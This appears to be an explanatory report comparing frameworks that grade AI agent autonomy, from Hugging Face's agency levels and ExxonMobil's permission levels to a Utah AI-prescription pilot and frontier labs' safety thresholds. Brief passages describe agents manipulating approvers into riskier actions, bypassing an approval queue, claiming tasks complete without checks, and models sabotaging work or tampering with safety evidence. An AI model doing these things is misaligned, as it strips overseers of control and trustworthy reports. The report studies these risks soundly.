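The scale began as advice for programmers. InfoQ (2025) attributes the thinking behind smolagents to the Hugging Face engineers Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf, who argued that most real-life problems do not fit a predetermined workflow. Their levels of "agency" describe how much a model influences a program, and a higher level was not meant to be better. Hugging Face's guide recommends ordinary code wherever a fixed workflow can handle every request, because a model that controls a program's flow can make mistakes.

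Hugging Face has published several versions of the table since then. Its agents course has a five-row version credited to the smolagents guide, whose own table now has six rows. A third version appeared on 13 January 2025 in *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, a Hugging Face blog post on the ethics of agents, and Mitchell and colleagues' paper followed in February.

| Version | Highest band | What people control there |
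|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face course | Multi-step agents and multi-agent systems | Not stated |
| smolagents guide | Multi-agent systems and code agents | Not stated |
| Blog post, January 2025 | Fully autonomous agents | The developer defines high-level functions |
| Mitchell and colleagues, February 2025 | Fully autonomous agents | Nothing listed |

In the guide, a code agent is one that acts by writing code. It can define its own tools and start other agents. The example, `def custom_tool(args): ...`, begins a new Python function. Code agents get three stars out of three, the same as multi-agent systems, in which one agent's workflow can start another's. Multi-step agents have three stars in the course but two in the guide. The guide's table has no "fully autonomous" label and no column for who is in control.

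The blog post added both. It was about what people give up when they use agents, so it made sense to describe each level by how control is divided. The post also moved multi-agent systems from their own row to a note under the table, on the grounds that systems at any level can work together. That left code-writing as the only entry at the highest level.

Even there, in the blog post's version, the developer still "defines high-level functions a system can do", while the system controls "all possible functions and when they are done". The wording is a little obscure. For the surfing company, it might mean that the developers decide that the agent answers customers and makes bookings, and the model writes whatever detailed functions those jobs need. At the level below, the developers would write the detailed functions too.

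In the paper's table, the entry for the top level is the single word "System". The paper also uses "Human" where the blog post had "developer". Both changes may only be abbreviations, since every entry in that column is shorter than before. But they make the top level sound considerably more extreme, because a reader could conclude from the table that no person controls anything, when the blog post says that programmers no longer write the details.

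### "Beyond predefined constraints"

The paper defines fully autonomous agents more narrowly in its text than in its table. The text describes them as "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The table's definition requires only that the model create and execute new code. Many agents meet the table's definition but not the text's.

Hugging Face's own code agents, for example, are fully autonomous according to the table because they write and run new code, but not according to the text, because they do so entirely within predefined constraints. By default, according to Hugging Face, the code they write can call only the tools the developer has provided and some safe built-in functions, such as those for printing text and doing arithmetic. It can't load additional software libraries unless they are on a safe list, which the developer can extend. Hugging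 Face's *Python code executors*, the technical reference for the part of smolagents that runs the code, gives a default time limit of 30 seconds.

It also isn't clear what counts as a constraint. The blog post's qualifier, "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer", refers to limits on the code, while the paper's phrase could cover any limit. Suppose the surfing company lets its agent write any Python code, but runs the code in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to the company's bank account. The agent seems to be fully autonomous by the blog post's definition because its code options are unconstrained, but not by the paper's, since the sandbox is presumably a predefined constraint.

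Almost no agents reach the top level if any outside limit disqualifies them, because a sensible company always sets some, but many reach it if outside limits don't count. Anthropic describes environments for running code as increasingly common for agents, and recommends that agents write code to use their tools because it lets them load only the tools they need. The coding agent that repaired a login fault would also be at the top level, since it edits a program and then runs it. Such agents may still not have full control in any wider sense.

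### Reasons to grade program control

A developer can place a system on this scale by reading its code. If the model's output only goes to the screen, the system is a simple processor. If the output decides whether a loop continues, the system is at least a multi-step agent. This method doesn't require a set of tasks, experts for comparison or agreement on what "all conditions" means. Two reviewers reading the same code should usually agree on who controls the program, except in confusing cases such as tool calls.

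The grade also doesn't depend on the model's skill. A weak model that writes faulty programs is at the same level as an excellent one if the software runs whatever either writes. This is useful to someone who has to secure the system, because faulty code can delete a file as easily as good code can, and the precautions have to be in place before anyone knows how good the model is. Hugging Face notes that agents that only call tools produce structured requests, which software can check strictly, while code agents are less predictable and need a secure place to run. A developer who knows the level knows which of these problems to prepare for.

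The top level changes what developers can know in advance. With tool calls, Hugging Face says, developers "must define all possible actions in advance". The surfing company's multi-step agent has four tools, so over ten steps it could call them in 4¹⁰ sequences. That is a little over a million, even without counting different arguments, and too many for anyone to review. But every step uses one of four functions that somebody at the company wrote or chose, so a manager can check what harm each could do. At the top level, the agent writes its own functions, and the company has no such list to check.

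This argument needs the qualifier "beyond predefined constraints," which the table omits. If the agent's code can use only the four tools and some arithmetic, the manager can still list the building blocks, and the new programs only combine them. The combinations still matter, because a loop in the agent's code could call a messaging tool a thousand times in a single step, while an agent that requests tools one at a time would need a thousand passes. But the manager has much less to worry about than if the code could load any library and connect to any website. The break is clearest when the agent's code can do things that no developer selected, which seems close to what the qualifier means.

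The boundary between calling tools and running self-written code can also be easy to miss. If a developer sets `add_base_tools=True` on a smolagents agent that only calls tools, the agent gets the default toolbox, which includes a Python interpreter that runs any program the model passes to it. The agent still looks like a multi-step agent with a fixed list of tools, but it can use the interpreter to write new ones. Anyone who grades a system by its code therefore has to read what each tool does as well as the main loop.

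*What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (Chase, 2024) draws the line in much the same place. It describes six levels for applications built with LangChain, a rival company's set of tools for agent developers: code with no model in it, a single call to a model, a fixed chain of calls, a router, a "state machine" (a router in a loop) and an autonomous agent. A state machine still limits which actions the system can take, whereas an autonomous agent starts to decide for itself which steps are available, by changing its instructions, tools or code.

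*What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) distinguishes LangChain's levels by who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and what steps are available. These criteria are easier to apply than Hugging Face's "what", "when" and "how". In a fixed chain, the model decides only the outputs. In a router or a state machine, it also decides the next step, and at the highest level it decides all three. By these criteria, a tool call belongs with the routers if the model picks the tool, and with the chains if it only fills in the details.

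The two companies' top levels differ slightly, since an agent that rewrote its own instructions but never wrote a program could reach Chase's but not Hugging Face's. Ou describes the top level as an agent that builds and remembers its own tools, and gives the example of Voyager, which learned skills in the video game Minecraft and reused them in later runs. The surfing agent might not reach Ou's top level, because it threw away the program it wrote to compare arrival days. Remembering seems an important addition for predicting what an agent will do next month, since an agent that keeps its tools gradually becomes a different system from the one its developers examined.

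These scales are good at separating systems that share a name. Lassiter and Bent complain that people use "agent" both for a system that calls tools and for one that independently pursues an objective over many steps, although the two need different tests. A developer can tell them apart by checking whether the model runs in a loop.

The scales are much less informative about the user. Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels correspond to less code from developers and less input from users, but the example code supports only the first claim. None of the five lines shows how often a person gives instructions or whether anyone can refuse a step. A router that sorts a company's email overnight with nobody watching is one level above the bottom, while a coding agent whose user reads and approves every command before it runs is at the top.

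## Scales based on the role and authority people keep

A scale that graded what people do instead of what the code allows would reverse the order of the unattended email router and the closely supervised coding agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents this way, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent at the lowest level could therefore run with no human involved, if another agent were operating it.

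### One request, five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang imagine the same agent at all five levels to show that the level is a matter of design. The agent can operate a computer through the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with its user. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

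At L1 the user plans the work, deciding, for example, to read existing reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code once the user starts analysing a dataset.

At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article.

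The L3 agent leads the work, but it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. A user who wants to see the research questions before any data analysis begins has to say so, and the agent then rewrites the plan.

At L4 the agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and returns to the user only when it gets stuck or needs a password or approval for something consequential. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm that a casual document in bullet points will do. An L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

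At L5 the user makes the request and gets a finished report. If something blocks the agent, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to avoid the problem.

| Level | User's role | Controls the user has during the work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Directs the whole workflow, and calls on the agent or accepts its suggestions before it acts |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan and the agent's work, reassigns tasks, takes over at any time |
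| L3 | Consultant | Comments, asks for changes, pauses the agent and has it redo steps, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Approves or rejects actions, including types chosen in advance, and supplies missing credentials |
| L5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

All five versions have the same tool for running code, so a developer who graded them by program control would probably see little difference between them.

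L5 requires both that the agent not need its user and that the user have no way to get involved. A coding agent that never asks for help but lets its user type a correction halfway through meets only the first condition. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels for regulated work such as public administration. Its top level is considerably weaker, because the observer "can intervene". Under the original definition, a developer whose agent never needs help would still have to remove the user's controls to reach L5, which seems an odd design choice.

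The off-switch is also a crude control. Stopping an agent halfway through writing a report does little damage, but stopping it halfway through moving records between two databases could leave both databases wrong.

L4 has a different weakness in that it depends on the approver paying attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how to prevent "rubber stamping", and how to detect an agent with aims of its own that gradually persuades a bored user to approve riskier actions. They also note that an agent may have difficulty identifying which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

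### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) all work at the oil company ExxonMobil. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission*, describes a framework for deciding who at the company will use an agent and who will answer for it. The framework grades what an agent can do (its Autonomous Capability Level, C1 to C5) separately from what the company lets it do (its Allowed Autonomy Level, A1 to A5). They compare this to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval.

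| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What people do once it is in use (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | "Hands on": call the agent for one limited task at a time |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | "Instructions on": take its advice and carry out the work themselves |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that people define | "Eyes on": supervise as it acts across a workflow |
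| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": set goals and limits, then deal with exceptions |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitoring it and adapting | "Mind off": set policies, within which the agent decides and acts |

In this scheme, a user would ask a C3 agent to "analyze this dataset" and a C4 agent to "build a market analysis report", and the C4 agent would find the data itself.

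The two grades meet in a decision procedure:

1. Reviewers assess the capability of the whole system. The result sets a ceiling, so a C3 agent can have at most A3.
2. They ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, using the company's existing risk questionnaires. They consider the possible impact, whether people could reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable.
3. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level.
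4. If it is too high even at A1, the company doesn't deploy the agent and has it redesigned.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step, where Zheng and colleagues tell other organisations to use their own risk assessments. Two companies could therefore follow the procedure correctly and give the same agent different levels.

The order of the lower levels is also slightly strange. An A1 agent carries out small tasks when someone calls it, while an A2 agent only gives advice, so A2 seems to involve less action than A1. A2 probably ranks higher because bad advice can affect a larger decision, whereas a mistake at A1 stays within one task and the person who called the agent can correct it.

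Each of the three highest levels transfers more control to the agent. At A3, either a person approves the agent's actions, or the actions must be reversible or have some other limit on the damage they can do. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled archive meets the second condition because someone can restore the earlier version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant does not. At A4, nobody approves individual steps, even irreversible ones, so people have to prevent problems in advance by setting goals and limits.

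At A5 the company delegates its authority to make decisions. People write the policies and boundaries before the agent starts, and the agent then operates without people intervening or routinely reversing its decisions. The company remains accountable, and a failure by the agent counts as a failure of the company's governance. Examples are self-running supply chains and unmanned factories. According to the paper, most real applications will likely stay between A1 and A3.

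The agent that wrote the economics report at L5 would probably rate only A4 here, since a person gave it the goal and the job was a single report. An A5 agent runs part of an organisation. Unlike an L5 observer, the people responsible for an A5 agent keep control over the rules it follows, though the agent also controls far more than an L5 agent does.

An agent governed by rules of this kind can still ask questions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and either refers the matter to someone or does nothing outside it. In one version, riskier actions require more certainty that the rules permit them. An agent that was 95% sure a refund was within policy might pay out $20 but ask about $20,000.

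### Two agents held below their capability

ExxonMobil's main example is a system that finds and fills gaps in drilling-sensor data. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of it to specialised agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to diagnose the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialist is C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the combination C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the work, so reviewing the agents one at a time would have set the ceiling too low.

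The company allows the system only A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other programs rely on or waste a lot of computing power, so a supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The company considers A3 safe enough because people can check the repaired data against the original source, each specialist takes only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. The last reason is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the paper also warns of "silent" losses of data quality, and people can't reverse errors they haven't noticed.

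A2, in which the system recommends repairs and people make them, would also have been workable. The company could move between the two levels as it gets better at undoing mistakes, without reassessing the system's capability.

A second system helps engineers deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3, and the company holds it at A2 because its conclusions are hard to verify independently and an engineer can't undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. At A2, a mistake results in a flawed recommendation, which an engineer has a chance to catch.

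These cases show that a large company can separate permission from capability in practice. They provide less support for the levels it chose, because the paper doesn't report error rates or incidents for either system or compare outcomes at different levels.

### Levels that an agent can lose

ExxonMobil's reviewers set a level and revisit it when circumstances change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes this adjustment automatic. Its prototype controls a trading agent through a Trading Governance Profile (TGP) with levels A0 to A4. The labels resemble ExxonMobil's but have different meanings. For example, an agent that can only propose an order is at A1 in the TGP but would be at A2 at ExxonMobil. Under normal conditions in the main test, the agent operates at A3, where it places live orders by itself up to a set value.

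The top level, A4, adds delegation to subordinate actors such as other agents. This deserves a separate level because an agent that can appoint others decides who else uses its authority, and a limit of $10,000 per order restricts spending much less if ten subordinates can each place one. But delegation exists only in the design, since Shajari has not tested the controls on it.

The main test changes the market but not the agent. The agent's owner has set an absolute ceiling of $30,000 per order, and current policy allows $10,000 at A3. The market then enters a state in which the agent has not been evaluated. The evidence for the agent's safety is still genuine but no longer applies, so the system lowers the agent from A3 to A1, cuts the limit to $1,000 and withdraws permission for live trading. The agent regains its authority when the market returns to normal.

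Each change of authority also gets a new number, and a gateway refuses any order approved under an old number. In another test, this stopped an outdated order before it reached a simulated broker. This matters because lowering an agent's level achieves little if its earlier orders can still go through.

These results show little more than that the mechanism follows its rules. Shajari built both the system and the tests, and fed each change in conditions directly to the program. In a real market crash, the system would first have to detect that conditions had changed.

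In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), both at Intel, propose levels for coding agents that depend on evidence about the agents' work. An agent must pass a "gate" to get each level for a class of tasks, and it automatically loses the level if its results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | Apply every change | None |
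| L1 | Edit files | Approve its work | A record that separates completed edits from attempted ones |
| L2 | Edit and return work without approval of each step | Review whatever is unverified or disputed | Proof of each claim, or a warning that there is none |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | A trail of exact file versions, and proof for at least 95% of tasks reported complete |
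| L4 | Merge changes into the product and release it | Set policy and review audits | Signed records of origin, independent tests and a record that people can replay |

They analysed 45 sessions with a coding agent to see how far current work is from these gates. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim. The other 42% had some proof, while the proposed threshold for L3 is 95%.

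Even the 42% is generous in one way, because the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether the code passed. But the prototype also misses any checks people made outside the agent. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the figures are only a rough guide to coding agents in general. The gates are proposals, and Khan and Kumar K S have not yet built the part of the system that would enforce them.

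At both their top level and ExxonMobil's, people set policy and the agent acts within it. But in Soei, an L4 agent automatically loses its level after bad results. Soei also places running several agents below unattended release, while TGP adds delegation only at its top level. This suggests that delegation and freedom from supervision are separate kinds of authority, which any single scale has to put in a somewhat arbitrary order.

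### How far autonomy is a matter of choice

The examples so far suggest that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, at least when lowering that autonomy. The research agent could work at any of five levels, and ExxonMobil could run its C4 system at A2 or A3. Shajari applied two policies to the same evidence and the same market change. The cautious policy lowered the agent to A1 with a $1,000 limit, while the more tolerant one kept it at A3 with a $5,000 limit.

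Increasing autonomy is harder. By Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition, a weak research agent with no approval steps is an L5 agent, but it will write bad reports. They acknowledge that small errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. Any agent can therefore operate at L5, but its capability determines whether that is workable, much as in Morris and colleagues' idea of "unlocking" levels.

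ExxonMobil makes this limit a rule, which goes too far in some cases. ExxonMobil would presumably class the unattended calculator agent as C1, with a ceiling of A1, so a person would have to call it each time. That seems unnecessary for an agent that decides almost nothing.

Agents also need certain skills to work at the middle levels. An L3 agent has to judge what its user knows and when to ask, and an L4 agent has to recognise when an action is consequential. An agent that is excellent at economics but poor at these judgments might work better at L2, where the user can see everything and take over. Mirsky's surgical robot raises the same problem because it must know when to call a surgeon. Moving an agent to a lower level therefore isn't always an easy way to make it safer, since that level may require a skill the agent lacks.

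Safin and Balta make a different objection, about agency rather than capability. They grade agency in five steps, from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The more autonomous an agent is, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so its agency should be limited to what the model can reliably handle alone. An agent that scans new laws all day and posts summaries on an internal page can run unattended. An agent that updates official records is acceptable if an official triggers each step. An agent that files contracts in official records without approval is the hardest to justify, because it combines high agency with high autonomy.

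This is good advice, and it is compatible with the claim that autonomy and agency are separate. A developer can build the contract-filing agent, but the objection is that they usually shouldn't. Safin and Balta themselves draw the two as independent axes, with curves for the combinations that work equally well. They describe the curves as a sketch and don't derive them from data.

The more serious problem is that an L4 agent and an L5 agent can pose similar risks, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang concede. In their example, an L5 agent can earn money on its own, while an L4 agent fails unless its user approves one step, which the user would simply approve. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use this example to criticise company safety frameworks that assess only whether an agent can finish a task alone, but it also counts against using their own levels as a guide to risk.

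An approver who understands the request, has time to read it and is free to refuse can prevent harm, but someone who approves four hundred requests a day probably can't. The autonomy level shows only that an approval step exists. Designers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, up to a limit that depends on its capability, but choosing a lower level improves safety only if the people who remain involved can change what happens.

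### Certificates and autonomy cases

Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest making the developer's choice public through an autonomy certificate. This is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. An independent body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

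To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent will operate at a stated level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. For an L3 certificate, the developer might show that the agent reliably consults its user before choosing which data to trust. The certifier would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

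Certificates could help people combine agents. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it. Certificates could also help testers focus on the right component. For an L4 or L5 agent, this is long-term planning, and for an L2 or L3 agent, it is deciding when to ask for user input.

Because no level is higher than L5, the phrase "no higher" lets every agent, however incompetent, pass an L5 autonomy case. A certificate at that level would need separate evidence of competence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has a rule that would help by requiring agents at higher levels to face more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark, but it leaves engineers to set the numbers.

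At the lower levels, the certifier has to establish both that the agent usually stays within the limits of its certificate and that it can't exceed them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a queue that was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a human approved them. An audit found ways to bypass the queue that a test would have missed if the agent had used the queue every time.

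A new tool or environment would also invalidate a certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal, although minor changes could go through faster. Renewal works when the developer makes the change, but in Shajari's trading test the market changed by itself, and an existing certificate would have continued to permit A3.

### Handing over acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 transfers one kind of medical decision from doctors to an AI system in stages. The company Nolla Health offers adults a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system covers only treatments applied to the skin and excludes severe acne. It selects only from preapproved treatments, using images of the patient's face and structured clinical data.

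For the first 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly reviews, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company promising to review 10% of cases each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated by the system. Both could be true if doctors review part of the monthly sample each week.

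The most important transfer happens after the 100th patient, when doctors can no longer stop a bad prescription and can only correct it once the patient may already be using it. Moving to sampling saves the doctors more work, and it means nobody reads most prescriptions unless something goes wrong.

As in Soei, the system must meet set conditions before it moves to the next stage. According to ABC News, these are written approval from the state and targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The stage that requires doctors' prior approval lasts at least four weeks, and the stage in which doctors review every case afterwards lasts at least eight.

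These conditions are sensible but not very demanding. Nolla Health had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so the 95% target is below its starting point. Seeing no serious events among 100 patients is also weak evidence, because there would be about a 5% chance of that even if the true rate were 3%. With 500 patients, the same is true of a rate of 0.6%. While doctors approve everything in advance, the absence of serious events reflects their judgment as well as the AI's. The agreement rate is more informative at that stage because it shows what the AI would have done alone. Mistakes with acne creams usually do little harm, which is presumably part of why the company chose them.

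On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, the user is whoever makes the request, which in the pilot is the patient. The patient does the same things throughout, so the level doesn't change unless the doctors count as users too. ExxonMobil's permission levels show more of the change. Prior approval is A3. Review afterwards could still be A3 if it counts as a way of limiting damage, and otherwise it is A4. Sampling is at least A4. The AI's permission increases, but its list of treatments stays the same and nothing in the plan requires it to become more capable.

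Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that in an earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, physicians would review the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class before "full automation". Counting by drug class is a good idea when a system handles many medicines, because a good record with one class is weak evidence of how the system will perform with another.

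The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring the acne system and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The agreement lasts twelve months and grants relief from certain state rules, but it does not endorse the technology.

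Utah's permission may not be enough for the AI to prescribe. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Gerke asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether only licensed human physicians may issue such prescriptions.

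## The highest autonomy thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

ExxonMobil's reviewers know what job an agent will do before they set its level. The companies that develop the underlying models usually don't know this, because customers will use the same model for thousands of tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, regardless of who uses the model or how closely they supervise it.

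### How a capability threshold works

To set a threshold, a company describes a dangerous ability and the harm it could cause. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or the company can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards attached to the threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each category of risk. Before deploying a model that reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

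Much like ExxonMobil's capability levels, these thresholds are based on what a model could do. Adding approval steps to an agent therefore doesn't bring its model back below a threshold.

A model can look safer than it is if testers don't try hard enough to bring out the ability they are testing for. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk from this was low.

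Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that since October 2024 it has asked for an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict. The change is reasonable because tests go out of date quickly, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, since nobody can say beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold.

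### From self-replication to AI research

The first frameworks treated autonomy as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to spread and survive without human help. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had a category called "model autonomy". The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, listed Autonomy as a separate domain (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*).

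All three companies have since moved away from this. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. The same update added a threshold for AI research.

OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that autonomous replication became a "research category", for risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well. AI self-improvement became a fully tracked category. OpenAI also stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), leaving High and Critical as the only levels. Google DeepMind dropped its Autonomy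 domain and now covers similar risks under AI research and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend).

The highest thresholds therefore now depend on whether an agent can do one job, AI research, without people, or whether it could evade human monitoring, rather than on whether it can operate without people in general. This seems like an improvement because, as Johnson and colleagues argued in 2011, a grade for autonomy means little without a stated task.

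### What each company treats as the top

The table gives the highest thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind's definitions are those of version 3.0, from September 2025.

| Company | Automation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
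| OpenAI ("Critical") | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, meeting either test is enough to cross the threshold. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the two tests are separate thresholds, and automation is the higher one.

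Anthropic's version is the most detailed. Its automation test is whether models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. Its acceleration test compares the current rate of progress with two baselines. One is the fastest rate over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research, and the other is the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect.

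Doubling this rate means making two years of progress in one. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output probably wouldn't double the rate, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

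The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, addresses a case in which AI research would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy ideas had run out, but AI systems brought it back up to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet Anthropic would not count the acceleration test as met, because the two effects may continue to cancel out and the threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process. This makes sense as a definition of runaway progress, but it is a poor measure of how much of the research AI systems are doing, since they could be doing most of it in this case.

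OpenAI sets a higher standard than Anthropic on both tests, with a fivefold speed-up instead of a doubling and "superhuman" ability instead of ability that matches the staff's. A laboratory whose models did all of its research about as well as its employees would cross Anthropic's threshold, but it might not cross OpenAI's until progress became much faster. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. Handing over a job doesn't require superhuman skill, so Anthropic's standard seems closer to the point at which control would pass to AI.

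In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a different kind of top level, based on a model's ability to undermine human control. Its "instrumental reasoning" thresholds concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to do so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, reports that the company has now merged its misalignment and AI research domains.

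Anthropic has separate thresholds for AI research and for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The second covers systems with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The systems must also have extensive access to sensitive assets, and people must rely on them heavily. Unlike the AI research threshold, this one therefore depends on permission and use as well as capability, so a company could keep a capable model below it by giving the model little access.

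### What crossing a threshold triggers

For automated research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to check its models' behaviour systematically and to test its safeguards with internal attacks that find more weaknesses than outside bug hunters do. If it omits important information from the public version of a report on such a model, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version.

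Its recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team couldn't steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that even the chief executive couldn't bypass its internal controls. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

The largest change from Anthropic's earlier policies is a narrower commitment to pause development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two main situations: when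 it has a clear lead, or when every competitor at the same level has strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It can still pause at other times, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may well be true, but it also means the commitment is weakest in a close race with careless competitors, when outsiders would most want it to hold.

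OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI's red line* points out that the framework never defines that standard, so outsiders can't tell how long a halt would last or what would end it.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case showing that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. For its advanced AI research thresholds, Google DeepMind (2025) extended this safety case review from public releases to large-scale internal use. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" to watch in some domains. The review of version 3.1 is positive about these levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

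### Why the thresholds centre on AI research

Anthropic argues that if models greatly speed up AI progress, every other ability on its list, including help with biological weapons, could arrive before anyone has prepared for it. It also treats the automation of AI research as an early warning for the automation of other fields, such as weapons development and robotics. This is partly because AI research suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess than research in those fields.

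AI research is connected to loss of control because a model doing it inside a developer's own systems could influence how the company trains its successors, and could tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Anthropic warns that by the time models reach the research threshold, they might be producing much of that evidence themselves. Safeguards that apply only when a model goes on sale would come too late, so all three companies now consider models they haven't released.

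Because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, they leave out much ordinary autonomy. An agent that pays a company's suppliers unsupervised for months can stay below every threshold, even if it makes expensive mistakes. A company deciding whether to let an agent do that job needs something more like ExxonMobil's procedure.

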